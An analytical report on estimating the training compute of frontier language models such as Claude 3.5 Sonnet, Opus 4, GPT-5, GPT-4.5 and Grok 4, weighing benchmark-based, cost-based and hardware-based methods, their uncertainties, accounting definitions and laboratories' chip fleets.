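A model can score well because its developer used a lot of compute or used it efficiently. The fitted curve can't separate these two causes, so it overestimates the training compute of efficient models. Denain notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones trained with the same compute.

The size of this bias depends on how fast training methods improve, and estimates vary widely. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year and guesses that the rate is now about four times a year. His guess includes cheaper hardware, so it overstates the gain per FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on a common scale, found faster progress than earlier work did, but its results were broadly consistent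 with that work. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* thought the post's figures were too high but three times a year was too low.

If the models used to fit the curve are on average a year older than the model in question, the estimate will be too high by one year's progress. If progress is 1.68 times a year, an estimate of 3.6e25 should be 2.1e25. If it is four times a year, the estimate should be 9e24, which is below the EU's threshold.

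Some benchmarks drift faster than others. Li found that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month among open models of the same size, compared with 0.6 points for MMLU and almost nothing for SimpleQA, a test of plain factual recall. Some of this rise reflects extra compute rather than bias, because developers have also been training models of a given size on more data. But if better methods accounted for only a quarter of a year's rise on GPQA Diamond, or 6 points, an estimate from a year-old curve would be about three times too high, using Denain's 12 points per order of magnitude of compute.

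Distillation and post-training make it even harder to infer training compute from test scores. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model's scores partly reflect compute spent on the larger model. Post-training, the training done after pre-training, can raise scores a lot with little compute. Amodei wrote that raising spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". Models that reason at length before answering are also harder to estimate, because they use extra compute for each answer. Epoch does not apply the method to such models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3.

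Epoch's remedy is to fit the curves only to models of similar efficiency. It first fits a curve to Meta's Llama 3 models, then keeps only models that score at least as well for their compute as that curve predicts. This removes older, less efficient models that would have inflated the compute estimates for newer ones. But Epoch thinks the models it wanted to estimate, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were probably more efficient than Llama 3, so the estimates are likely still somewhat too high. The filter also leaves fewer models for fitting the curves.

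Epoch sometimes gives no figure for a model released well after the reference models. It declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from test scores because the result would probably have been too high. It appears to have made an exception for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, which it estimated at 6.4e25.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet suits the method fairly well. Anthropic released it in June 2024, between the first Llama 3 models and the 405B version, so less than a year of progress separates it from the models on the curve. The median estimate across benchmarks was 3.6e25 FLOP, close to the 3.8e25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B. That was the largest model in Epoch's test, so the estimate needs little extrapolation.

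If Epoch's error figures mean that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of five of the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, then 90% fall within a factor of about 3.9. That gives a 90% interval from 9.3e24 to 1.4e26 FLOP and about a 6% chance that the true figure is below 1e25.

As separate evidence, Amodei wrote in his essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier. He also denied that a larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. The Decoder linked the denial to speculation that Anthropic had used synthetic data from an unreleased model, Opus 3.5. If Amodei is right, distillation from such a model did not inflate the scores. He had a reason to give a low figure, because he was arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek had not made training dramatically cheaper, but he was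 also in a position to know the actual cost.

The same phrase about cost leads to a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the next part explains. Applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it agrees with the estimate from scores, and this agreement means more than the one between the two GPT-4 calculations did, because the scores and the cost come from different sources. If their errors are independent and the cost range is a 90% interval, the combined half-width on the logarithmic scale is

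1 / √(1/0.587² + 1/0.479²) ≈ 0.371,

where 0.587 is the half-width from the scores and 0.479 the half-width from the cost. The combined estimate is about 3.4e25, with a 90% interval from 1.5e25 to 8.0e25.

This calculation assumes that estimates from the scores are as likely to be too high as too low. Correcting for their average upward error, a factor of 1.4, would reduce 3.6e25 to 2.5e25. Epoch also seems to favor a lower figure than the one it recorded. In its notes on Claude Opus 4, it says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took "around 1-4e25 FLOP", which has a geometric midpoint of 2e25.

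### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reason at length before answering, so its scores are a poor guide to its training compute. Epoch relied instead on a remark from Anthropic, reported in a correction at the top of *A new generation of AIs*, a post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing. Mollick had at first counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Anthropic then told him that the model would not be considered a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

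To turn dollars into FLOP, an estimator divides by the price of a chip-hour and multiplies by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour. Epoch's list gives a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP but not the prices behind it. Plausible assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989e12 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, come close to both ends:

- Low: $20 million ÷ $2.00 an hour = 1.0e7 chip-hours. At 30% utilization, that is 1.1e25 FLOP.
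- High: $80 million ÷ $1.50 an hour = 5.3e7 chip-hours. At 50% utilization, that is 9.5e25 FLOP.

Most of the range's width comes from the words "a few tens", which account for a factor of four here. Price contributes a factor of 1.3 and utilization a factor of 1.7. The low case combines every low assumption and the high case every high one, which makes the result uncertain by a factor of three either way. If the three errors were independent and each range were a 90% interval, that factor would be 2.1.

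The choice of chip is also a guess, because Anthropic uses chips from several makers. With A100s at $1 an hour and 35% utilization, as in the GPT-4 leak, $20 million to $80 million would buy only 7.9e24 to 3.1e25 FLOP. The upper end of Epoch's range has better support, because Anthropic said this was not a 1e26 FLOP model, which implies the same limit without any assumption about prices.

The recorded value of 3.4e25 is close to the geometric midpoint of the range, √(1.1e25 × 1.0e26) ≈ 3.3e25, which is its centre on a logarithmic scale. The small difference may come from rounding. The ordinary average of the two ends is higher, at 5.6e25. At $2.00 an hour and 40% utilization, 3.4e25 FLOP on H100s would cost about $48 million, which fits Anthropic's phrase.

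Amodei's remark does not specify what Anthropic counted. He distinguishes the cost of training a model from the much larger cost of research and development, so the figure probably excludes experiments and failed attempts. If Anthropic built the model on a base it had already trained, the figure might exclude that training too, in which case total compute would be higher than the figure implies.

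An estimate based on scores alone would probably have been worse. Mollick described Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark results as similar to those of xAI's Grok 3. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 was trained with 4.6e26 FLOP, about 14 times its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has made no comparable remark about Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, so Epoch reasoned from other models. It started from its range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assumed that Anthropic used more compute for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 is a larger model, so Epoch thought it "almost certainly" took more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps about as much as GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. Epoch concluded that Opus 4 probably took between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP.

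The recorded value of 1.5e26 is well above 1.0e26, the geometric midpoint of the range from 5e25 to 2e26. If that range were the central 90% of a normal distribution on a log scale, there would be about an 83% chance that the true figure was below 1.5e26. Epoch may have thought the upper part of the range more likely, but it doesn't explain the choice. The value is also exactly three times the 5.0e25 that Epoch records for Sonnet 4, so Epoch may have calculated it from that figure.

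The comparison with "next-generation" models does little to narrow the compute estimate, because Epoch's own figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 differ by a factor of seven. Its figure for Grok 3 is also more than twice the top of the range for Opus 4.

The range for Opus 4 is also surprisingly narrow. It extends a factor of two either way from its midpoint, compared with three for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Epoch labels Opus 4 Speculative and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Low-precision. The database's factor of 31 for Speculative records would give Opus 4 a range of 4.8e24 to 4.7e27 FLOP, which is too wide. But a factor of two is hard to justify when the estimate comes from a chain of comparisons that starts with a model whose own compute is uncertain by more than that.

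### Model size from price, speed and knowledge

Another approach is to estimate the number of parameters, one input to the training compute formula of 6 × parameters × tokens. Larger models are slower and more expensive to run, so the price and speed at which a company serves a model give some evidence of its size. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

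OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil modeled how fast and cheaply Nvidia H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4. GPT-4o's price and speed fitted a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters, though he warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. Allowing for Anthropic's profit margin, he guessed that it had 400 billion parameters.

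Both figures start from GPT-4's leaked count of 1.8 trillion parameters, so an error in the leak would carry over. They also depend on profit margins that outsiders don't know. Still, the guess of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits its estimated training compute of 3.6e25 FLOP. If all the parameters were active for every token, that compute would correspond to 15 trillion training tokens, about the same as for Llama 3.1 405B. If the model was a mixture of experts, the number of tokens could be much higher.

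Li estimates a model's size from its answers to questions about obscure facts, which doesn't require assumptions about prices. A model can't work out a fact such as the founding year of a minor museum, so it has to store it, and larger models store more such facts. Li fitted a line to 93 open models of known size and found that scores rose about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extended a factor of 3.2 either way. Unlike GPQA Diamond, the questions showed no clear drift over time.

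The main difficulty with Claude is that some versions decline to answer when unsure, and Li's scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. For Opus models without extended reasoning, Li estimates 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline after 4.6 to refusals rather than smaller models.

The distortion can be large. Opus 4 answered 51.1% correctly, which corresponds to only about 50 billion parameters on Li's line. Opus 4.1, which Anthropic described as a post-training update to Opus 4, came out at 847 billion when it was allowed to reason first. The estimates differ by a factor of 17, though the two networks are probably nearly identical. Li therefore treats the results for models that often refuse as lower bounds. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*,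 also obtains lower bounds, by measuring how well models have memorised well-known texts.

Even an accurate estimate of the model's size would leave its training compute uncertain. Li found that knowledge in mixture-of-experts models follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for each token, but training compute depends on the number used for each token.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

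Anthropic has not since disclosed a compute figure that would settle any of these estimates. The closest disclosure is the spending in its IPO filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing in the first half of 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. The article estimates that at least $1.20 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides compute among these.

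Training with 1.5e26 FLOP would cost about $210 million at $2.00 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, and the top of Epoch's range for Opus 4 would cost about $280 million. Both fit easily within $1.20 billion, but so would a figure several times higher, so the filing is consistent with the estimate but doesn't make it more precise.

### Keeping imputed values out of scaling studies

Epoch warns researchers to exclude compute figures derived from test scores when they study how compute affects test scores. Its database has a field for the estimation method so that they can filter these records out.

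Including models whose compute was inferred from their scores would make the argument circular. Suppose a researcher has ten models with known compute and fits a line to their scores on one benchmark, after converting the scores to a scale on which the sigmoid is straight. The researcher then uses the line to estimate compute for ten more models with a similar spread of scores, and fits the line again to all twenty. The new points lie exactly on the old line, so its slope doesn't change. But the standard error of the slope falls by about half, as though the researcher had collected new evidence. Using the median of many benchmarks would scatter the new points a little, but they would still lie too close to the line. Multiple imputation, which a later section describes, would preserve the uncertainty about each estimated value, but it wouldn't turn the scores into independent evidence about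 compute.

The imputed values would also hide improvements in training methods. If Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1.8e25 FLOP, the model matched the scores of a typical 3.6e25 FLOP model with half the compute. Researchers who used the imputed 3.6e25 would think its efficiency was ordinary. With enough such records, they could conclude that efficiency had stopped improving, because the imputed values are based on the assumption that models with equal scores used equal compute.

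Li had a similar problem with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its answers had helped determine which questions went into the second-hardest tier, so its score there was high by construction. Li left the whole Gemini 3 family out of the size estimates.

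## GPT-5 and Grok 4, where the size of a training phase is unknown

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. Each model went through two main training phases. For most earlier models, the second phase used so little compute that estimators could ignore it. For these two, it may have used anywhere from a tenth as much compute as the first phase to more than the first phase, and neither company has published a figure.

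### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in existing text. All of the text is available in advance, so the chips can process many tokens at once and stay fairly busy.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own output. The developer supplies a problem, such as a programming task, and the model generates several attempts at it. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A "reasoning model" has had a lot of this training and works through a problem at length before it answers.

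In reinforcement learning, attempts can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which the model has to generate one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. At every step the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting. Utilization is therefore lower than in pre-training, but it is unclear by how much. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and the geometric midpoints of these ranges, 10% and 3.2%, differ by a factor of about three.

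A large second training phase makes compute harder to estimate by every method. Counting operations requires the number of tokens that the model generated and learned from, which outsiders don't know. The hardware formula needs separate figures for the second phase's chip time and utilization. Test scores don't help either, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The unknown size of post-training mattered little while that phase was small. Until recently, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI assumed that post-training used between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. This thirtyfold range changes the total by a factor of only 1.3, because post-training compute is added to the base model's compute.

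The phase then grew quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer that started at 1% of pre-training would reach 100% in eight months, and an estimator who misdated the developer's decision about the size of its run by four months would get the size of the phase wrong by a factor of ten.

### GPT-5's total

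Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's reinforcement learning used 10% to 200% as much compute as its pre-training. Its median estimate for the total is 5e25 FLOP, and it thinks the true figure is probably under 1e26.

These numbers imply a size for pre-training, given an assumption about how likely each share is. Suppose the share is log-uniform, which makes every doubling equally likely, so that 10–20% has the same probability as 100–200%. The median share is then the geometric mean of the two ends:

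√(0.10 × 2.00) ≈ 0.45

The total is pre-training × (1 + share), so pre-training comes to 5e25 / 1.45 ≈ 3.5e25 FLOP. With that held fixed, the totals are:

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8e25 |
| 45% | 5.0e25 |
| 100% | 6.9e25 |
| 200% | 1.0e26 |

A twentyfold range in the share produces a 2.7-fold range in the total. The median is closer to the low end of that range, at 1.3 times the lowest total, while the highest total is 2.1 times the median.

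The estimate depends heavily on the choice of a log-uniform distribution. If every percentage point were equally likely instead, the median share would be 105%, and the same pre-training run would give a median total of 7.1e25. The probability that OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training would also rise from 23% to slightly over 50%. A log-uniform share is a sensible default when only the order of magnitude is known, but OpenAI has published nothing that favors either distribution.

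GPT-5's pre-training compute is also uncertain. The implied 3.5e25 FLOP is close to the 3.8e25 that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, so Epoch may have assumed a base model of about that scale. But in its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch gave GPT-4o an 80% range of 1e25 to 5e25. If GPT-5's pre-training compute were known exactly, the total would have about a 2% chance of exceeding 1e26. If pre-training instead has a 90% interval extending a factor of two either way, the chance is about 12%. Both results are consistent with "probably under 1e26".

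Epoch's estimate would be badly wrong if GPT-5's base model were very different from the one it assumes. One commentator has sketched a GPT-5 with 250 billion active parameters and 300 trillion training tokens, which would require 4.5e26 FLOP for pre-training alone, nine times Epoch's total. The commentator considered that many tokens unlikely and meant only to show that a fairly small model could still have taken a lot of compute to train. But the 10–200% range covers only uncertainty about the second phase, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the first was ten times larger than Epoch supposes.

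### Ranking GPT-5 below GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5, though the exact numbers for both are uncertain.

The evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from hardware. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Both are 80% ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Epoch needed a cost, so it multiplied chip time by a price and never converted it to FLOP. With the geometric midpoints of the ranges, the conversion is:

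- 63,200 chips × 122 days × 24 hours = 1.85e8 H100-hours
- 1.85e8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s = 6.6e26 FLOP at full speed
- 6.6e26 FLOP × 0.39 utilization = 2.6e26 FLOP

If Epoch's usual 30–50% for utilization is also an 80% range, and the errors in chip count, training time and utilization are independent, the combined 80% interval is 1.4e26 to 4.7e26 FLOP. Even 40,000 chips running for 90 days at 30% utilization would have performed 9.2e25 FLOP, nearly twice the median estimate for GPT-5.

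The two medians differ by a factor of five, which is more than the uncertainty in either. If GPT-5's pre-training compute is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the chance that GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 is only 1% or 2%. The ranking can also be right even if both estimates are wrong. For example, if Epoch overestimates the utilization that OpenAI achieves, both models might have used less compute than Epoch thinks, but their order would probably stay the same.

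Epoch's other estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25 FLOP, was apparently inferred from test scores and fits badly with this. If it were right, GPT-5 would have used more compute than GPT-4.5 whenever its reinforcement learning compute exceeded 85% of its pre-training compute, which has a 28% chance under the log-uniform assumption. But 6.4e25 would imply a utilization below 10% at the middle of the hardware ranges, and only 21% with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, so the hardware-based estimate is more believable. The score-based method usually overestimates compute, so its low result suggests that GPT-4.5 gained less from its compute than the models used to fit the curves.

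Epoch AI uses a rough illustration to show how GPT-5 could be better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, although better models have usually taken more. In the illustration, OpenAI spends $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the newer reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. The dollar amounts are also illustrative, since 1.85e8 H100-hours would cost roughly $390 million at the middle of Epoch's price range.

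Epoch infers that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because there wasn't time. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and good problems to train on take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected something called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Transformer quotes a similar explanation from Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who wrote that pre-training "isn't dead" but is on hold until the returns on reasoning level off. These explanations are inferences about motives and don't show how many chips OpenAI used, but they make a better model with less training compute unsurprising.

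### Grok 4 and the meaning of "equal compute"

xAI said a little more about Grok 4, but loosely. The opening slide of its launch presentation suggested that pre-training had used as much compute as for Grok 3, the previous model, and that reinforcement learning had used as much again. Equal compute could mean an equal number of operations or an equal amount of chip time, and because utilization differs between the phases, the two readings give different totals.

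Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague". Elsewhere, it estimates the total training compute at approximately 5e26 FLOP and calls Grok 4's training run the largest known.

Several commentators have built the total from its parts instead. They start with Grok 3's pre-training, as 100,000 H100s running for about three months at 40% utilization, with the chip's peak rounded to 1e15 FLOP/s:

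100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 1e15 × 0.40 = 3.1e26 FLOP

This amounts to 216 million chip-hours, close to the 200 million that R&D World reports for Grok 3. They then take the slide to mean that reinforcement learning used the same amount of chip time. If chip utilization during reinforcement learning was a third or a quarter of the pre-training level, this phase added between 8e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, bringing the total to about 4e26 FLOP.

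Another version puts utilization in reinforcement learning at a fifth of that in pre-training, which lowers the total to 3.7e26. It bases this on xAI's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Chips process input in parallel, much as in pre-training, and generate output one token at a time, as in reinforcement learning. If the prices reflect chip time, generating output is a fifth as efficient as processing input. Profit margins could easily distort that ratio, but the total doesn't depend on it much. With equal chip time, the midpoints of Denain and Wu's two ranges for reinforcement learning would give 4.5e26 or 3.5e26.

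| Reconstruction | Total, FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 5e26 | 246 million |
| Equal chip time, a third to a quarter of the utilization | 4.0e26 | 432 million |
| Equal chip time, a fifth of the utilization | 3.7e26 | 432 million |
| Equal operations | 6.2e26 | 860 million to 1.1 billion |
| Equal chip time, 8-bit arithmetic | 8e26 | 432 million |

Epoch estimates more FLOP for Grok 4 than the commentators do but far fewer chip-hours, so they disagree about more than utilization during reinforcement learning. If Grok 3 took 200 million chip-hours, Epoch's figure leaves only 46 million for everything that came after, less than a quarter of the pre-training time. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $860 million by the commentators' estimate and about $490 million by Epoch's.

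The literal reading, that pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal operations, is hard to reconcile with the release dates. At a third to a quarter of pretraining's utilization, reinforcement learning would have needed 650 to 860 million chip-hours, or 135 to 180 days on 200,000 chips. xAI released Grok 4 less than five months after Grok 3, so the lower end is just possible if the whole cluster did nothing else.

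### Which number format fits Epoch's figures

Epoch's 246 million hours and 5e26 FLOP do not sit together easily. Dividing the FLOP by what the chips could have done at full speed gives the utilization:

- 16-bit: 246e6 hours × 3,600 × 989e12 FLOP/s = 8.8e26 FLOP, so 5e26 requires 57%
- 8-bit: twice that peak speed gives 1.75e27 FLOP, so 5e26 requires 29%

The first value is above Epoch's usual 30–50%, which would be odd for a run with a long reinforcement learning phase. Rounding doesn't explain the excess, because 4.5e26 would still require 51%. The second value is just below the usual range. If the two figures describe the same run, xAI probably did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic.

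Grok 3 has the same mismatch. Epoch AI lists it at 4.6e26 FLOP, which would require 65% utilization in 16-bit or 32% in 8-bit over the reported 200 million chip-hours. So the mismatch may come from the figures that Epoch scaled up. A ratio between xAI's supercomputers may also have influenced the FLOP figure. It is about 15 times Epoch's 3.0e25 for Grok-2, and R&D World reports Musk as saying that xAI's new supercomputer might be closer to 15 times than ten times as powerful as its old one. If so, the FLOP figure and the chip-hours came from different evidence, and no single utilization rate has to reconcile them.

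Compute totals also depend on the number format, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If xAI ran the commentators' version in 8-bit at the same utilization, its total would double to 8e26, even with the same chips running for the same time.

Epoch AI's cost estimate shows how an interval can leave out the main uncertainty. Epoch calculated the cost in two ways, once from rental prices and once from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, and both came to $490 million. But both calculations use the same figure of 246 million hours, which Epoch warns is subject to "significant uncertainty." The rental calculation varies only the price, from $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, so its range of about $470 million to $540 million doesn't include uncertainty about the hours.

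### Listing, weighting or giving the outer range

The five reconstructions of Grok 4's training compute range from 3.7e26 to 8e26 FLOP. Reporting only these extremes is brief and avoids judging which reconstruction is right, but it conveys poorly what is known, because the least plausible estimate has as much influence on the range as the best one. It also doesn't avoid judgment entirely. A figure of 4e27 to 6e27 has circulated online, which another commentator took for a factor-of-ten error. At 40% utilization in 16-bit, 4e27 FLOP would have kept 200,000 H100s busy for about 19 months. Someone has to decide to exclude this figure, or the upper end of the range rises to 6e27.

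An outer range can also be too narrow, because it runs between central estimates and leaves out the error in each. The 3.7e26 estimate is uncertain, partly because the pre-training run may have lasted two months or four.

Weighting deals with both problems but requires inventing some numbers. An illustrative mixture gives 45% to equal chip time in 16-bit at about 4e26, 35% to Epoch's 5e26, 15% to the 8-bit version and 5% to equal operations. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way at the 90% level, the mixture has a median of 4.8e26 and a 90% interval from 2.9e26 to 9.1e26. An analyst who finds the 8-bit explanation more convincing might use weights of 25%, 30%, 40% and 5%, which give a median of 5.7e26 and an interval from 3.1e26 to 1.1e27. The medians differ by only about 20%, even though the two sets of weights differ sharply.

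The two 16-bit versions with equal chip time count as one here because they differ in only one assumption. Weighting every row of the table equally would have counted that scenario twice, just because two people wrote down slightly different versions of it. The rows also aren't really independent, since they all rely on the same vague statements about Grok 3, and Epoch's 5e26 may already be an 8-bit figure.

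Of the three methods, only listing the members keeps each FLOP estimate paired with its chip-hours. Someone estimating xAI's electricity use needs both figures, because the reconstruction with 4e26 FLOP took 432 million chip-hours and the one with 5e26 took 246 million. A distribution over FLOP hides this difference. An unweighted list is enough for applying a rule with a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, since all five members exceed it. Weights are needed to judge whether Grok 4 used more compute than GPT-4.5, whose 80% interval extends to 4.7e26 FLOP.

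For Grok 4, it is probably best to report the list with a suggested weight beside each member, so that readers can substitute their own weights. For GPT-5, a continuous distribution works better than three or four named cases, because the main unknown is a single quantity that could take any value in a range.

When Denain and Wu added up the training costs of each company's models by Monte Carlo simulation, they drew one price and one utilization for each type of training in every round and applied them to all the models. They reasoned that these values reflect conditions in the market or the period more than the individual model. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low values cancel in the sum, making the interval too narrow.

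### What counts as training compute

All the totals above cover only the final training run. GPT-5 ranks below GPT-4.5 on that measure, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included, because its research budget had grown so much. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. Counting all of that spending would multiply the dollar figures by four to ten. It would multiply FLOP by less, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

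Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the broadest definition with a worked-out justification, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count all the technical work that goes into a model, including data creation, abandoned versions and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learns from. They worry that if a law exempts some activity, developers will move compute into it. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, and open models or datasets obtained free from others. But they suggest counting anything the same developer released openly within about the previous six months, so that a company can't publish a half-finished model to exclude the work that went into it.

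The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a much narrower count. According to Casper and colleagues, its guidance would include only end-to-end training and leave out recomputation and discarded branches. They argue that this would let developers omit substantial parts of the process.

Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure leaves out the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, and they conclude that the actual cost was "much greater". How much greater is less clear, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model. Adding the teacher therefore means adding R1's extra training, not a second pre-training run. If R1's total included V3 and V3's included R1, the base model would also count twice. Some double counting may be tolerable for a legal threshold, but it would be an error in a study of how much compute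 the industry uses.

Synthetic data raises the same problem for GPT-5. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated data for it, and leaves the question open. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used GPT-4.5 this way. If it did, an estimate could also include the compute used to generate the data without counting GPT-4.5's training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with a trillion active parameters would use about 2e24 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens.

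| What the total includes | GPT-5, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 3.5e25 |
| Reinforcement learning as well | 5.0e25 |
| Generating a trillion synthetic tokens as well | 5.2e25 |
| Training GPT-4.5 as the teacher as well | 3.1e26 |

The last two rows are hypothetical. They show that the choice of definition could change the estimate by a factor of nine, while uncertainty about reinforcement learning changes it by a factor of 2.7. Under the definition in the last row, GPT-5 would necessarily rank above GPT-4.5, because its total would include GPT-4.5's.

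In reinforcement learning, it is also unclear how much of the computation spent generating attempts should count. Suppose a model generates four attempts of equal length at each problem and training uses only one of them. For every token in the attempt used, generating all four takes 4 × 2 = 8 operations per parameter and the update takes 6. The total is 14 if every attempt counts and 6 if only the update does. Epoch AI's main measure of utilization excludes computations that don't ultimately affect the model, which might leave out the discarded attempts. Casper and colleagues would presumably include them, since they want to count operations that the hardware performs even when the final model didn't strictly need them.

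Publishing the components separately would avoid most of these disputes. A copy of Epoch's data on DataHub, updated in March 2026, has columns for post-training compute, compute used for distillation or synthetic data, and lower and upper bounds on the total. Readers can apply whichever definition they need where those columns are filled, but developers rarely disclose the numbers.

### Closed models of 2026

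No public estimate of training compute seems to exist for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten posts from 4 November to 3 December 2026, on subjects such as chip shipments, spending and tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on real work, but none estimates the training compute of a new closed model. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but gave no number. Commentators had projected 4e27 to 8e27 FLOP for models trained on a planned cluster of 400,000 newer Nvidia chips, assuming three months of pre-training and three of reinforcement learning. That range is what the cluster could deliver, and OpenAI has not confirmed how much of that capacity any model used.

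## Five laboratories' chip fleets and spending as limits on their training runs

A company can train models only on chips it has access to. Its fleet, or whole stock of chips, limits how large any of its training runs could have been, including runs it has disclosed nothing about. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

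The fleets mix many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The totals include rented chips and cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

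| Laboratory | Median, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Factor either way | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.3 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 1.6 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 1.4 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 1.6 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
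| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 1.1 | Chip counts at two sites |

These are credible intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch's staff say they chose its input distributions with "some guesswork".

### From power and ownership to chips

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert power capacity into numbers of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation.

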